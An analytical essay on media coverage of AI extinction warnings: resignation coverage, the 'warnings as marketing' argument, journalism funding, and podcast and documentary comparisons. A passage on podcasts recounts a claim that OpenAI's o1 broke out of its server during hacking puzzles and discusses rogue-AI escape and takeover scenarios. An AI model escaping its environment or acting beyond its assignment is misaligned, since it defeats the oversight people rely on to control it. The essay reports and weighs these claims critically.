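Parts of the thread were alarmist. Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". Nuclear weapons can already kill a large part of humanity, while the AI he feared is still a prediction. He may be right that AI is more dangerous, but nobody has evidence that would justify saying so without a "could" or an "I think". His sentence about what AI developers believe was accurate, so it was not alarmist.

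The written news reports compared above mostly repeated his claims without making them stronger. Axios added urgency by merging the deadlines. The headline on Chivers's article about Christiano added severity by replacing loss of control with extinction. None of the five reports changed "could" to "will".

Anyone who knew the coverage only through some of its critics would think newspapers had reported as fact that AI would kill everyone. Prévost's title means "AI is going to kill us all", and Bode wrote that the press had told the public software was "poised to kill" everybody on the planet. These critics may have had television or social media in mind, where the language could well have been stronger.

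The reports were more often incomplete than exaggerated. The AP's article covered a dispute about motives, in which sceptics suspected marketing and Coxon denied it. It quoted no researcher who could explain why they thought extinction unlikely, and it did not mention how widely researchers' estimates vary. Quoting one would not have been false balance, because experts disagree. Weight-of-evidence reporting would have needed only a sentence or two, for instance on the median answers in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

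Some coverage risked the opposite fault, encouraging readers to dismiss Coxon before they had heard his argument. The Information titled its piece *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*, and Gizmodo called him a "Doomlord". Coxon told Time that the word "doomer" was "kind of insane", given what the companies' own chief executives had said in public.

Trump's word "hoax" was false reassurance. A hoax is a deliberate deception, and nobody has shown that the researchers were lying about what they believed. Fox also described what Trump had dismissed differently in its two summaries of Graham's column, as "extinction fears" in one and "AI safety fears" in the other. The second phrase would include the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to in July, which were not a hoax. Bode accused Trump of deliberately mixing the doomsday talk with well-founded concerns about AI.

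The OECD's monitor handled the distinction better. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) classed the event as a hazard, not an incident, because no harm had occurred but future harm was plausible. But a resignation isn't itself dangerous, and if the monitor counts warnings as hazards, its total will rise whenever more people speak up, even if AI hasn't become riskier.

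### What politicians did

Politicians reacted quickly. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Lichtenberg. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

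Sanders made his statement in response to the thread. The thread's influence on his bill is less clear, because he had already called for AI safeguards and regulation. Coxon may have affected the bill's timing more than its aims.

The cause of the White House's actions is even harder to establish. On 29 September Trump and several AI companies signed voluntary commitments, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In December the White House said that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Bode wrote in late September that nothing had changed and that no AI regulation in the public interest had passed. He was right about regulation, since the commitments were voluntary, but his claim that nothing had changed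 now looks too strong.

The commitments came three weeks after Coxon's thread, but they also followed the July break-ins and a letter that month in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also issued warnings days before Coxon resigned. Any of these, alone or together, could have prompted the White House to act. A draft of the commitments from before 8 September would show that the work had begun without Coxon, and an official's account of why the administration acted that month might show that the coverage had sped it up.

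## Are warnings a sales pitch? Interests behind the claims and the coverage

Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation thread, "This is not a marketing stunt." He was anticipating a suspicion, common since at least 2023, that people in the AI industry who call their product deadly are also advertising it. Critics are suspicious of the press too, because people with strong views about AI fund some of the reporting.

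### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. It means criticism that accepts and spreads technology makers' exaggerated claims about the power of their products. Ordinary hype uses such claims to promise benefits that the evidence doesn't support, while criti-hype treats them as a reason for alarm.

For example, the campaigner Tristan Harris said that social media designers' decisions would give two billion people thoughts they had not intended to have. Vinsel pointed out that Harris had offered no evidence that designers could do this, according to *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, a 2023 Techdirt article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt. Advertisers would love to buy space on a service with that power, so Harris's criticism could also have helped the companies sell advertising.

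Even a frightening warning that benefits a company is criti-hype only if it is exaggerated, and with AI people usually disagree about whether it is. Citing the industry's 2025 forecasts about AI and mathematics as a reason to worry would have looked like criti-hype, but several of those forecasts came true. A warning can also be criti-hype when the person giving it is sincere, as Harris may have been.

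Some writers now use the term for companies that criticise themselves. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defined it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech" and applied it to Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Unlike Vinsel's definition, this one requires a motive, which is hard to prove. Jones does take the risk of AI-built biological weapons seriously, and complains that constant hyperbole makes people less likely to believe in it.

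### The marketing argument

A professor of communication at Boston College, Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement. The full argument that warnings are marketing has four steps:

1. Talk of extinction implies that AI is extremely powerful.
2. Belief in that power raises a company's value or helps it win favourable rules.
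3. Companies know this, and it is why they warn.
4. The public should therefore discount the warnings.

Serazio makes the first step of the argument by joking that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. This step is fairly sound. Deadly things aren't always useful, as anthrax shows, but the skills that supposedly make AI deadly, such as planning and persuasion, are also skills that businesses pay for.

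The second step works better for investors than for customers. Serazio argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history. When he wrote in October, Anthropic and OpenAI were considering selling shares to the public. Anthropic did so on 19 November, ten weeks after Coxon's thread, and the Associated Press called it the biggest such sale ever. A widely reported extinction scare evidently hadn't deterred investors, but that doesn't mean it attracted them, since they could also see how good Anthropic's models were and how much customers were paying for them.

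Serazio's own research provides some of the best evidence against the second step as it applies to customers. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the ones he describes, AI organises book clubs and helps write children's fan letters. If companies thought fear sold subscriptions, they would presumably use it in their advertisements. Serazio explains the commercials as an attempt to make a deeply unpopular technology acceptable, which suggests that fear may also lose the companies customers.

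Warnings might also lead to rules that favour the companies issuing them. Jones raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, since new rules can hurt small companies more than big ones. Complying with a law that costs each company $10 million would take 0.02% of revenue from a company that makes $50 billion a year and 10% from one that makes $100 million. However, lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it burdens the large labs that would supposedly benefit from it. A lab could still gain if the law required something that the lab already did and its large rivals did not.

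The third step has the least support. In her Techdirt article, Weiss-Blatt wrote that frightening language was part of OpenAI's marketing strategy, and cited a series of alarming remarks by Sam Altman as evidence. The remarks show that he often talked about danger, but not why. One of them dates from 2016, when OpenAI was a new nonprofit with no chatbot to sell.

Serazio avoids having to prove intent by calling the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". So does the science writer Philip Ball (2026). In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, he accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith but thought their alarmism might work as salesmanship anyway. Leaving intent out makes the argument easier to defend, but it also weakens the case for discounting the warnings, because if nobody issues them to make money, the money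 doesn't explain why they were issued.

A lab could fill up with people who sincerely believe AI could be dangerous, without anyone planning it. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to start AI companies, work for them and invest in them. Many of them will also think something so powerful could be dangerous.

### How much should a motive count?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that advanced AI will be extremely dangerous, then hears a lab warn that it will be. If labs would give that warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it wasn't, the reader's estimate should rise to about 14%. If labs would warn 90% of the time in either case, because warnings are good for business, the warning is no evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 5%.

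Even if the marketing argument is entirely right, it only means that the warning doesn't count as evidence. The reader goes back to 5%, not to zero, and has to look at other evidence. The estimate should fall below 5% only if labs warn more often when their products are safe than when they are dangerous. That could be true, because a company with a deadly product has a motive to hide the danger, as tobacco companies did for decades. But a reader who reasoned that way would take every warning from a company as a sign of safety, including the true ones.

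### Evidence against the marketing argument

Warnings about AI predate OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies' marketing departments didn't invent the fear, although they could have used it later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, 15 years before OpenAI was founded and 21 years before Anthropic.

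Some people also warn at their own expense. Coxon told Axios that he gave up his unvested Anthropic shares, although fame can be valuable too. *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, published in New Lines Magazine in 2023, argued that warnings about AI kept Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in the news and made them look like visionaries, but that both might well have believed what they said.

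Hubinger's case is different because he stayed at Anthropic. His estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone might impress an investor, but his admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence seems less likely to.

A safety scare can also lead to expensive regulation, and some people in the industry act as though they fear this. In 2025 OpenAI, which was fighting a lawsuit by Musk, sent a subpoena to Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on SB 53. Fortune (2025) reported that Encode refused to hand over documents, saying that Musk did not fund it. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly urged the company to work with its critics and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". The subpoena may, however, have had more to do with the lawsuit than with safety laws.

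Technology investors and AI firms have also paid for a campaign against regulation. Their political fund, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million when The Decoder reported on it. The fund says that a "vast force" wants to slow the use of AI and create a patchwork of rules. Its backers could still like the attention that warnings bring, as long as no strict law follows. But warnings can also lead to the regulation the backers are spending so much to prevent, so the fund is some evidence against the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch.

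The labs don't all have the same interests. Anthropic supported SB 53, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI safeguards. Anyone arguing about what "the industry" gains from fear has to specify which company they mean.

### What would decide the question

Internal documents would be the best evidence. A plan that recommended using extinction warnings to attract investors would largely prove the third step for that company. Private messages in which executives expressed the same fears to people who could not fund the company would count against it.

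Since Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, researchers can also test part of the second step with an event study. They would compare how Anthropic's share price changed on days when its staff gave prominent warnings with how the share prices of similar technology companies changed. They would need dozens of warnings, because a price can move for many reasons on any one day. If Anthropic's shares regularly rose more than the others, warnings would seem to raise its value, but the study couldn't show that anyone had issued them for that purpose.

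Another test is whether companies make large sacrifices because of the danger they describe. Anthropic temporarily halted some training after the July break-ins, which is a small piece of evidence that it does. If a lab warned of extinction but never delayed a profitable product, its warnings would look much more like advertising.

On present evidence, most people who issue these warnings seem to believe them, and some of their employers probably benefit from them. Reporters can mention that benefit without calling the warnings a trick.

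### The movements behind the warnings

Weiss-Blatt has since turned from the labs to two movements, rationalism and effective altruism. Rationalism grew up around the online forum LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason and make decisions. Effective altruism tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the most important causes. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argues that journalists quote warnings of catastrophe but rarely mention these movements or their funders. The funders she names are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud.

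She wants reporters to ask who is issuing a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. She also thinks an article about the Future of Life Institute's lobbying should mention the cryptocurrency donation of more than half a billion dollars it received in 2021. Readers would otherwise probably imagine a much smaller organisation.

Knowing about the movements helps a reporter judge how much weight to give agreement between sources. If five people who warn about AI learned the argument on the same forum and rely on the same donor, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had investigated the question separately.

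But the movements can't explain all the worry about AI, because the survey by Grace and colleagues covered AI researchers in general, and many of them were worried too. Weiss-Blatt also relies on her own reading for the claim that the press seldom mentions the movements. Someone could test it by sampling articles that quote the Future of Life Institute and counting how many name its funders.

Her evidence about the movements' influence also undermines her earlier case that fear was OpenAI's marketing. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, as writing in 2024 that the site's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He included OpenAI's founding team among those influenced. If he is right, these leaders believed in the danger before they had much to sell. But Habryka was describing his own website's influence and had an obvious reason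 to overestimate it.

Weiss-Blatt writes that optimists about AI build it while pessimists try to stop them. Anthropic fits neither description, because it both warns about AI and builds it. Her questions would be just as useful when an executive promises that AI will cure disease.

### Grants from the Tarbell Center

The movements' money reaches the press most visibly through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In October 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described the center as "close to the AI safety movement" and reported that it would spend the $10 million by the end of 2027. The money can fund newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

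*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the first two grants went to National Public Radio, with $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast presented by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for a desk that covers politics, money and power. Most future grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000. Over the previous four years, Tarbell had committed about $400,000, in grants of $1,000 to $20,000.

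The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism spends more on fellowships. Its *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom, and lists CBS News and *Time* among past hosts. The stipend for the 2025 class was $50,000, so 16 fellows would have cost $800,000 in stipends alone.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, records about $26 million in donations to Tarbell since 2022.

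| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gives away Moskovitz's fortune | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of Skype | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist projects | $0.6 million | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $0.15 million | Under 1% |

Cillian Crosson, who runs Tarbell, told Semafor that one firewall keeps donors out of the centre's work and another keeps the centre out of the journalism it pays for. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Roose said that Newton's newsletter had worked with Tarbell before and that the centre had not interfered.

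The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* charged that the fellows' stories amplify their funders' fears. But most of the subjects it lists are harms that already occur, such as chatbots encouraging eating disorders, deepfakes, biased models and data centres' energy use. Critics of extinction talk usually ask for more reporting on such harms. The newspaper also acknowledged that some fellows wrote favourable stories. It didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets, so readers can't tell whether the funding affected the choice of subjects.

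Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* is more hostile but makes a better argument. It points out that Tarbell can influence the news without editing stories, because it chooses which reporters and proposals to pay for. Independent judges score the proposals for reporting grants, but Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. A firewall between the centre and the newsroom can't remove that influence, which everyone who pays for journalism has, including newspaper owners.

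Dossier goes too far when it presents Tarbell as the explanation for the gloomy tone of AI news. At Dossier's figure of about $7,600 per article, $400,000 would pay for roughly 50 articles, while Allaham and colleagues found more than 42,000 articles about AI in one database search. The fellowships could matter more. In early 2025, Shakeel Hashim estimated that there were about 20 full-time AI journalists worldwide, not counting Tarbell's fellows, according to *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an essay by a Tarbell employee. By that rough count, the 16 fellows placed later that year would have made up more than two-fifths of the combined total. That was a large share for a single funder, though it has probably fallen since.

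The employee also writes in the essay that grantmakers value an extra AI journalist more than an extra AI policy or safety researcher, which suggests they see journalism as another way to make AI safe. But the employee distinguishes journalism from advocacy and tells people who only want to spread a conclusion that the job may not suit them. When a reader objected to the essay's criticism of sceptical articles, the employee agreed that sceptical coverage was legitimate.

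Marius Hobbhahn, who recommended a $10,000 grant to Tarbell, wrote on Manifund that its fellows had read the research they asked him about and made fewer factual errors than most journalists he dealt with. He is a supporter, but anyone could test his claim about errors by checking a sample of articles.

Critics of "doomers" usually pay too little attention to two of Tarbell's connections. Dossier notes that Moskovitz owns shares in Anthropic, and Tallinn led an early investment in the company. People who have funded nearly all of Tarbell's work may therefore gain if Anthropic does well, which matters whenever a grantee compares Anthropic with OpenAI. Creative Writing News lists Newton among the judges of Tarbell's reporting grants. NPR's money came from a separate programme, and nothing suggests that he judged his own application, but listeners to *Machine Gods* should know that he has both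 judged Tarbell's grants and worked on a project it funded.

Tarbell's disclosure rule works only if newsrooms follow it. According to Tani, NBC News added a note about the Future of Life Institute's funding to its story on OpenAI's legal threats only after OpenAI complained. The institute had supplied under 1% of the donations in Manifund's records, but it appeared in the story, so NBC should have disclosed the link from the start.

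### Did a publicity firm book Coxon's interviews?

On 24 September 2026 the technology publication Pirate Wires wrote on X that a public relations firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews. It said that the firm represented many prominent people in AI safety and that Coxon had denied working with any outside organisation. It also cited a source who said that DEY. had booked the safety campaigner Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the post to the conservative forum Free Republic the next day, in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*. The copied post contains no reply from Coxon or the firm.

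Pirate Wires did not name its sources, so its post is more a lead for other reporters than a finding. They could easily follow it up, because the producers who booked Coxon know who contacted them and probably still have the emails. If DEY. became involved after the thread had drawn 100 million views, Coxon may simply have needed help answering messages. If it booked Soares before the thread appeared, somebody there knew that the resignation was coming. Coxon did plan some publicity, since he gave The Wall Street Journal an interview before he posted.

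Hiring a publicist is ordinary, and Anthropic and OpenAI employ departments of them. Falsely denying having hired one would be more serious, because readers would then have reason to doubt Coxon on matters that only he witnessed. It would do little to weaken his best-known claim, that the people building AI fear it could kill everyone, because several of them confirmed this under their own names.

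### Money from the AI industry

Companies can influence coverage without paying anyone, because reporters often rely on them for information. A reporter who covers one lab full time needs its staff to keep answering calls, and reporters do not mention this dependence in the disclosure notes at the end of their articles.

AI companies also fund journalism. In September 2026 OpenAI promised another $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its products, to a fellowship programme run by the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that owns The Philadelphia Inquirer (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). The gift is the same size as Tarbell's new fund and received much less criticism. Lenfest's fellows help newsrooms to use AI, while Tarbell's grantees report on it. But a newsroom that builds its tools on OpenAI's products will find it harder to antagonise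 the company.

The Pulitzer Center accuses big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about extinction. The center also funds journalists itself. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, it offers nine journalists up to $25,000 each to report on the current effects of AI. The subject is worthwhile, but choosing it reflects the funder's view of which stories matter.

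Publishers have larger sums at stake in their dealings with the labs. OpenAI has paid many of them for the use of their articles. The New York Times instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using millions of its articles without permission. A publisher that OpenAI pays benefits if the company can keep paying, and one that is suing benefits if the public thinks the company behaves badly, but neither has an obvious interest in persuading readers that AI will kill them.

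A commercial deal doesn't always prevent critical reporting. On 22 May 2024, Vox published Kelsey Piper's documents about OpenAI's exit agreements. A week later, its parent company, Vox Media, announced a licensing deal with OpenAI that the two companies must have been negotiating for some time. This is only one case, and outsiders would probably never hear of a story that an editor dropped to protect a deal.

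Researchers could look for a smaller effect by comparing publishers' coverage before and after they signed. For example, if a group of newspapers criticised OpenAI in 40% of their articles about it before signing and 30% afterwards, while newspapers without a deal went from 40% to 33%, only three points of the ten-point drop could be due to the deals. The same method would work for newsrooms that take a Tarbell fellow.

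Industry-backed political groups also spend money on the public debate, and their funding can be hard to trace. Leading the Future funds Build American AI, an advocacy group that promotes the technology. In May 2026 the group's director, Nathan Leamer, texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that neither it nor any affiliated group had ever received money from OpenAI. Obsolete quotes a denial that OpenAI gave to *Wired*.

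Leamer may have been thinking of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who donated to Leading the Future in what the company calls a personal capacity. If so, the denials are accurate but not very informative. American law requires political action committees to name their donors but lets groups like Build American AI keep theirs private, so the records that could settle the matter may never become public.

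### What a report should disclose

Journalism had trouble with undisclosed funding long before ChatGPT. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the American broadcaster PBS began a two-year series in 2013 about a crisis in public employees' pensions without telling viewers that a foundation created by the billionaire John Arnold had paid $3.5 million for it. The foundation supported changes to public pensions. The crisis could have been real, but viewers had no reason to ask whether PBS would have covered it for two years without the money.

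An article about AI should say who paid for the reporting, if it wasn't the publisher, and whether the publisher sells articles to a company in the story or is suing it. It should also mention any shares its main sources own and any campaign or publicity firm that arranged an interview. This needn't take much space. Any report of Coxon's resignation could have included the sentence "Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested but still owns part of OpenAI."

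Reporters can't list every connection, and trying to would make an article unreadable. A sensible rule is to include a connection if it might change how much a reader trusts a particular statement, and to put it beside that statement. Dossier's argument shows a limit of disclosure, since readers can learn from a note who paid for an article but not which proposed articles went unfunded. Tarbell and other funders could help by publishing short descriptions of the proposals they reject.

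An interest is a reason to check a claim, and how much it should worry readers depends on what else supports the claim. Hubinger's extinction estimate rests on his own judgement, so his job and any shares he owns matter a good deal. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that the publication is a Tarbell project funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, and readers should know that when it writes about Tarbell's political opponents. But whether Leamer sent the text message is a matter of fact, which the funding doesn't change.

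## Podcasts, documentaries and online video

A newspaper reporter may print two sentences of an hour-long interview, while a podcast host usually publishes most of it. The reporter chooses which claims to include, looks for somebody who disagrees and can check facts before publication. In a long interview, the guest chooses most of the claims, and the host may hear some for the first time while recording.

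Podcast guests also have time to set out an argument. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), an interview by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, runs to roughly 7,000 words. That is long enough to cover all four premises of the extinction argument and several objections, which few news articles do.

### Who runs the programme

Programmes about AI risk often focus on the argument over it. In September 2026, the public radio station WNYC covered rival accounts of AI's power in *On the Media* and the uproar over Coxon's warning in *AI Doomsday?*, an hour of *The Brian Lehrer Show*. Andy Mills, who helped make the podcast series *The Last Invention*, told Info-Tech Research Group that his team had narrowed the debate to "three basic camps", including people who fear extinction. The series' producers say in Longview's *The AI Doomers* that they want a reputation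 for fairness. Even if the hosts treat all three camps fairly, they leave out anyone who belongs to none of them, so the choice of camps matters as much as how the hosts treat each one.

General-interest interview shows invite guests because they are interesting or have a new book. The Ezra Klein Show asked Eliezer Yudkowsky what made him so certain and why he had not persuaded more people. The episode page lists the Senate hearing and the newspaper article mentioned in the conversation, so listeners can look them up.

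Other programmes are run by people or groups with a position on AI risk. The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025) states the guest's conclusion as fact. In *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, Shapira asks whether his guest shares his belief that rogue AI is the looming threat to the planet. The linguist Emily Bender appears on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a programme whose sceptical view is clear from its name.

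A host's declared position isn't much of a problem, because listeners can allow for it. Hosts who declare one may also know the subject better than generalists do, and they don't always stick to their cause. Shapira's conversation covered concentrated power, trade and jobs for 25 minutes before reaching superintelligence. On Bender's programme, another speaker doubted an article's claim that technology leaders are trying to build what they read about in science fiction, although the claim would have fitted the show's position.

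A programme's title is often less careful than its contents. Info-Tech Research Group published an interview with Gregory Warner, host of *The Last Invention*, as *AI's Most Dangerous Truth*, with the subtitle "We've Already Lost Control". *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World*, a Fox News Radio podcast episode posted by Brothers (2026), also covered the Republican midterm convention and Donald Trump's proposal to send Americans $5,000 cheques.

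### A book and its publicity

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to ban attempts to build one. The book became a New York Times bestseller.

The authors gave many interviews. They spoke to the podcaster Sam Harris on 16 September in *Can We Survive AI?* (Harris, 2025). Soares appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast two days later and on Carnegie's a week after that. He discussed the book on Clearer Thinking in October, and also appeared on WNYC and on a show hosted by Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

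Soares made many of the same points each time. On both Carnegie's podcast and WNYC, he said that engineers grow AI systems without understanding the result, that a human runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, and that the world had already dealt with the hole in the ozone layer. He also compared the situation to the emperor's new clothes in both interviews. An author on tour can hardly avoid repetition, but somebody who hears Soares on four programmes may remember his argument as four people agreeing.

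The book's title expresses no doubt. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says the authors are cagey about their probability of extinction, but that it seems to be around 95–99%. Most researchers who worry about AI are less sure. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* explains that they doubt a single AI will rapidly become able to defeat all of humanity, and that even the people behind *AI 2027* expect several competing systems. Compared with what other worried experts believe, the title is alarmist.

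Astral Codex Ten also describes a dispute over tactics. Both sides say what they believe. Researchers who favour gradual measures also think moderate language will persuade more people, while Yudkowsky and Soares think blunt language will.

Interest in the subject then faded. In March 2026 Soares was the guest on the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Its introduction said that "more than 30,000 experts" had signed the 2023 pause letter. The letter did have that many signatures, but anyone could sign it, and many signatories were not experts. Six months after the episode, extinction was the lead story on the evening news.

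### Five episodes compared

The table compares five programmes, including WNYC's *Warnings From an AI Doomsayer* (a 2025 call-in interview with Soares) and PBS's *Will we be ready when AI goes rogue?* (a 17-minute extract, from 2026, of a weekly political discussion programme).

| Programme | Guests | What the host or callers questioned | Extinction and governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNYC, call-in interview | Soares and four callers | His certainty, and how an AI would actually kill people | Mostly extinction, with roughly a fifth on a ban |
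| Bateman and Soares | Soares | Whether the police could stop a rogue AI, and whether a treaty would work | Mostly extinction, with roughly a quarter on a treaty |
| WNYC, On the Media | Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker, then two journalists on other AI subjects | Accounts that exaggerate AI's power and accounts that minimise it | About 20 of 50 minutes on the debate over AI's dangers |
| WNYC, The Brian Lehrer Show | Will Oremus of The Atlantic and Andrew Prokop of Vox | The uproar over the warnings, and what governments could do | One guest for each |
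| PBS | Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic | Whether rogue AI is a sign of collapse or another needless scare | The danger and the government's lack of a plan |

Tiffany Hansen, who hosted the call-in interview, told listeners that she was "on the periphery" of the subject. She suggested that ChatGPT learns all the time from the people using it, and Soares, her guest, told her this was about two-thirds true.

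Hansen still asked a good question: "How are they going to kill me?" Soares mentioned robots, and an AI persuading people to manufacture a virus, then used the familiar comparison with losing to a chess master. Hansen didn't question the comparison, and asked next whether any AI company was "doing it right". Soares replied that none was close. Hansen didn't ask for an example, so a possible governance concern got only one line.

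Soares gave Hansen one concrete piece of evidence. He said OpenAI's model o1 was solving a series of puzzles when it broke out of its server and repaired a puzzle that the programmers had failed to set up. OpenAI's published safety report on o1 describes the puzzles as hacking exercises, a detail Soares didn't mention. The model's solution was still unexpected, but looking for a way into a computer system was part of its assignment.

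Jon Bateman, who hosted the Carnegie interview, pressed Soares harder. He asked why police and intelligence agencies couldn't deal with an escaped AI the way they deal with a terrorist group. Soares conceded that people might recover from some early losses of control. He then recalled being told ten years earlier that nobody would ever let an AI on the internet, but companies did so as soon as they could. This is a good reason to doubt promised precautions, but it doesn't show that law enforcement would fail.

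Bateman also asked why researchers who are trying to make AI safe would not succeed. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that the book barely addresses this objection, and Soares didn't answer it in the interview either. He replied that nobody would keep a bridge open if it had a 25% chance of collapsing. That is a reason to stop if the risk is 25%, but it doesn't address whether the researchers' methods will work. He promised to explain why he thought such figures were too low, but the conversation moved on to a treaty.

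Bateman was at his best on treaties because he had taken part in international discussions about limiting cyberattacks. He asked what would happen if a country with nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, ignored a ban. Soares said that other countries should start with diplomacy and monitoring, then try sabotage. His example was Stuxnet, a computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Few general-interest hosts could have replied on the spot, as Bateman did, that Stuxnet had only delayed the programme and that Israel and the United States later attacked Iran.

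In both interviews with Soares, the discussion of governance was almost entirely about a future international ban. Neither host asked whether any particular lab had kept a promise. Someone who thinks every lab is on course to kill everybody has little reason to mention that a safety test was late, so a host who wants to discuss it has to bring it up.

The three programmes from September 2026 relied on journalists, which gives listeners more distance from the people issuing warnings but also from the evidence. On the Media had taken a different approach to AI safety in June, when WNYC's *How Anthropic Became Holier Than Thou* examined the company's campaign to present itself as the ethical AI developer. A regular listener would have heard about both the marketing and the warnings, but someone who found one episode through a search would not.

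PBS's extract appeared four days before Coxon resigned. According to its online summary, AI "is about to go rogue" and the government has no plan for when it does. The summary presents this as fact, although its next sentence describes the speakers as discussing whether the fear is unnecessary.

### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. Vox's *No, AI is not the end of the world* (2026) reports that the film opens with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke predicting in 1964 that computers would out-think their makers.

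Roher first interviews people who expect catastrophe, and their answers frighten him. He then looks for reasons to be hopeful, and optimists give him some. He also hears from people concerned about AI's present harms, and he questions the heads of the labs. The film ends with a QR code for a website and a call to action by Tristan Harris, the campaigner whose claims about social media prompted the term "criti-hype".

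Among the interviewees, Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks and Daniel Kokotajlo warn of disaster. Bender and the journalist Karen Hao are among those who criticise the harms AI is already causing, and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis argues the optimistic case. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic also took part. Mark Zuckerberg declined, and Elon Musk agreed but did not appear.

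In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) accuses the film of "sane-washing", or making extreme views look moderate by leaving out their most extreme parts. The film doesn't mention that Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, or that Connor Leahy, another interviewee, wants a 20-year pause in AI development. She also objects that the film places Harris between the pessimists and the optimists, although his organisation received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly to coordinate messages among people who warn of extinction.

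Her complaint about omissions is strong. Viewers who find Yudkowsky persuasive about the danger would probably want to know what he thinks should be done about it. But Weiss-Blatt leaves things out too. She writes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose that governments "must bomb labs", whereas Soares told Bateman that force would be a last resort if diplomacy, monitoring and sabotage had all failed. His position is still extreme, since he would accept some risk of war with a nuclear power, but the conditions matter. She also says that Harris has argued against using AI to help with cancer. In the remark she quotes, he said he would not accept a cure for his mother's cancer if it meant that everyone died a year later.

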